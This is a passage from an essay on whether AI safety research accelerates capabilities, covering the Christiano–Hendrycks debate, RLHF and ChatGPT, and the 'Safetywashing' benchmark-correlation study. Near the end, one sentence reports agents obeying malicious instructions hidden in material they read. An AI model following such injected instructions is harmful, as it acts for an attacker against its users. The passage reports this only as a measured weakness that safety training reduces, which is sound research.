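Christiano rejected Altman's view as a reason to speed up. He cared about how safe AI systems are once they reach a given level of ability, and getting there sooner does not make them safer. But he also thought that avoiding safety work because it makes AI more capable would be a bad idea, since researchers would give up realistic approaches for small delays. He pointed out that unreliable models and confident false statements were major obstacles to selling AI, so practical work on robustness or honesty would nearly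 always make products more valuable.

Hendrycks answered that commercial value is not the same as general capability. Training image classifiers to withstand attackers, for example, lowers their accuracy on ImageNet. If this training became the best way to raise accuracy, he expected capabilities researchers to take it up quickly, and thought safety researchers should then work on something else. His reply settles the point about definitions, but a product that sells better can still attract investment and speed up the field. Hendrycks and Woodside had already conceded this in 2022, though they considered the effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly.

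Christiano wanted to weigh the two effects against each other. He would rather have 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities than 1 unit of safety and none of capabilities, where each unit takes about the same labor to find. His rule was to maximize

safety progress − *X* × acceleration,

where *X* is how much safety progress it would take to make up for a unit of acceleration. In his example, the first option is better as long as *X* is less than 9. He complained that he had not seen reasonable estimates from people who worried about externalities.

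Hendrycks agreed that improving the ratio was the underlying goal, but thought a strict rule would serve it better in practice. A driver who has been drinking may be fit to drive, but drivers who decide this case by case will too often choose to drive. Similarly, researchers have strong incentives to build impressive models, and can easily persuade themselves that the safety benefits justify it. Christiano did not think this case called for such a rule. Researchers who follow it give up good projects as well as bad ones. In a related discussion, another participant guessed that avoiding 30% of safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as reducing all safety work by 30%, partly because everyone would crowd into the remaining topics.

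Christiano roughly estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even adding 10% more capabilities researchers would speed it up by perhaps 3%, since researchers get in one another's way and progress also depends on computing power. Over 20 years, a 1% speedup would make a given level of AI arrive about two and a half months sooner.

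An average like this may hide rare large effects. Hendrycks and Woodside argued in 2022 that a few exceptional contributions account for most of the impact of research. If side effects follow the same pattern, one safety project could do a lot of harm even if most do none. Hendrycks's example was InstructGPT, a language model that an OpenAI alignment team had trained with human feedback to follow instructions. He thought it had made ChatGPT possible far earlier than it would otherwise have been. ChatGPT then made Google compete harder and drew billions of dollars into AI.

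Christiano blamed the way OpenAI released ChatGPT, free to everyone. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant much earlier and used it for research, attracting almost no attention. Altman's interview partly supports this. He said the model behind ChatGPT had been available to software developers for about ten months, and he had expected one of them to build something like ChatGPT. But the release might have attracted much less interest if the model had been bad at following instructions, so the training and the publicity probably both mattered.

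In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thought RLHF made little difference to companies' income at the time, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. A commenter found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of research investment would have, mostly because of RLHF. Neither could observe what would have happened without RLHF. If imitation was nearly as good, RLHF brought ChatGPT forward by months at most.

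Christiano also thought that some acceleration is offset by slower progress later, because researchers who find the easy improvements now leave fewer to find. If a project takes away a year now and slower progress later gives back half a year, the two cancel out if time shortly before AI becomes dangerous is twice as useful for safety as time now. He still believed that faster progress had probably been harmful since around GPT-3, but less harmful than it looked.

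Christiano and Hendrycks disagreed less about interpretability. Christiano thought any research that explained what models were doing could help people improve them. Hendrycks could not think of a leading model that owed its accuracy to such research. Another reader mentioned Hungry Hungry Hippos, a language-model design developed partly with ideas from interpretability. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines this design. A commenter on it knew of several researchers who credited interpretability for their advances, but of no such advance that had lasted as models grew. Because so few advances of any kind last, the commenter considered this weak evidence and did not conclude that publishing everything is safe.

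### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, tested how closely safety benchmarks follow general capabilities. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting an ordinary gain in capabilities as progress on safety.

The researchers gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varied most between models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capabilities score. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical and 0% if they are unrelated. If two rankings of five models are identical except that two neighbors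 are swapped, it is 90%.

Two of the benchmarks measured alignment with human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 questions.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench and the capabilities score | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena and the capabilities score | 62.1% |
| Two capability tests, on average | 67.5% |
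| Mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two US college entrance exams | 81.5% |

By this measure, the preference benchmarks were about as closely related to capabilities as capability tests were to one another. The computing power used in training predicted the rankings equally well. Some of the best models without chat training beat many chat models on MT-Bench. This evidence supports what Hendrycks and Woodside had written about user preferences, although some of the same people produced it.

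A high correlation in the study shows that more capable models score better on a safety benchmark. The 2022 rule concerned capabilities externalities, or whether a safety method makes a model more capable, which the study does not measure. Anomaly detection improves as models become more accurate, but Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended it because researchers can also improve it separately. A high correlation is therefore a good reason to distrust a company that offers a larger model's score as evidence of its safety work, but a much weaker reason to stop working on the safety problem the benchmark covers.

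A low correlation with capabilities proves little by itself, as Ren and colleagues recognized. A benchmark that scored models by coin flips would also have a low correlation. They also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capabilities, and recommended that researchers always measure this. That difficulty casts some doubt on the 2022 posts, in which Hendrycks and Woodside judged many research areas by argument, including some where almost nobody had yet built anything to measure.

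Later work on AI agents gives some support to the idea that safety can improve separately from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, describes gains in capability and safety as only partially correlated. For example, an agent's skill with software tools is largely separate from whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Safety training reduced such weaknesses substantially more than would be expected from greater capability alone.

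Other researchers have found problems with the safety metrics themselves. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) builds on the 2024 study and tests whether a model that judges other agents' behavior well also behaves safely. Across all the models tested, avoiding harmful tasks was almost unrelated to correctly recognizing records of harmless behavior. With only a few models, the result was unstable.

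*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks. Those labeled with the same capability tended to rank models in a similar order, but those labeled with the same safety concept did not. The safety benchmarks may still be well made, because a concept such as honesty can have several parts that do not improve together. But their disagreement makes the 2022 test harder to pass convincingly, because a method that raises one honesty score and leaves capabilities unchanged might show no improvement on another honesty benchmark.
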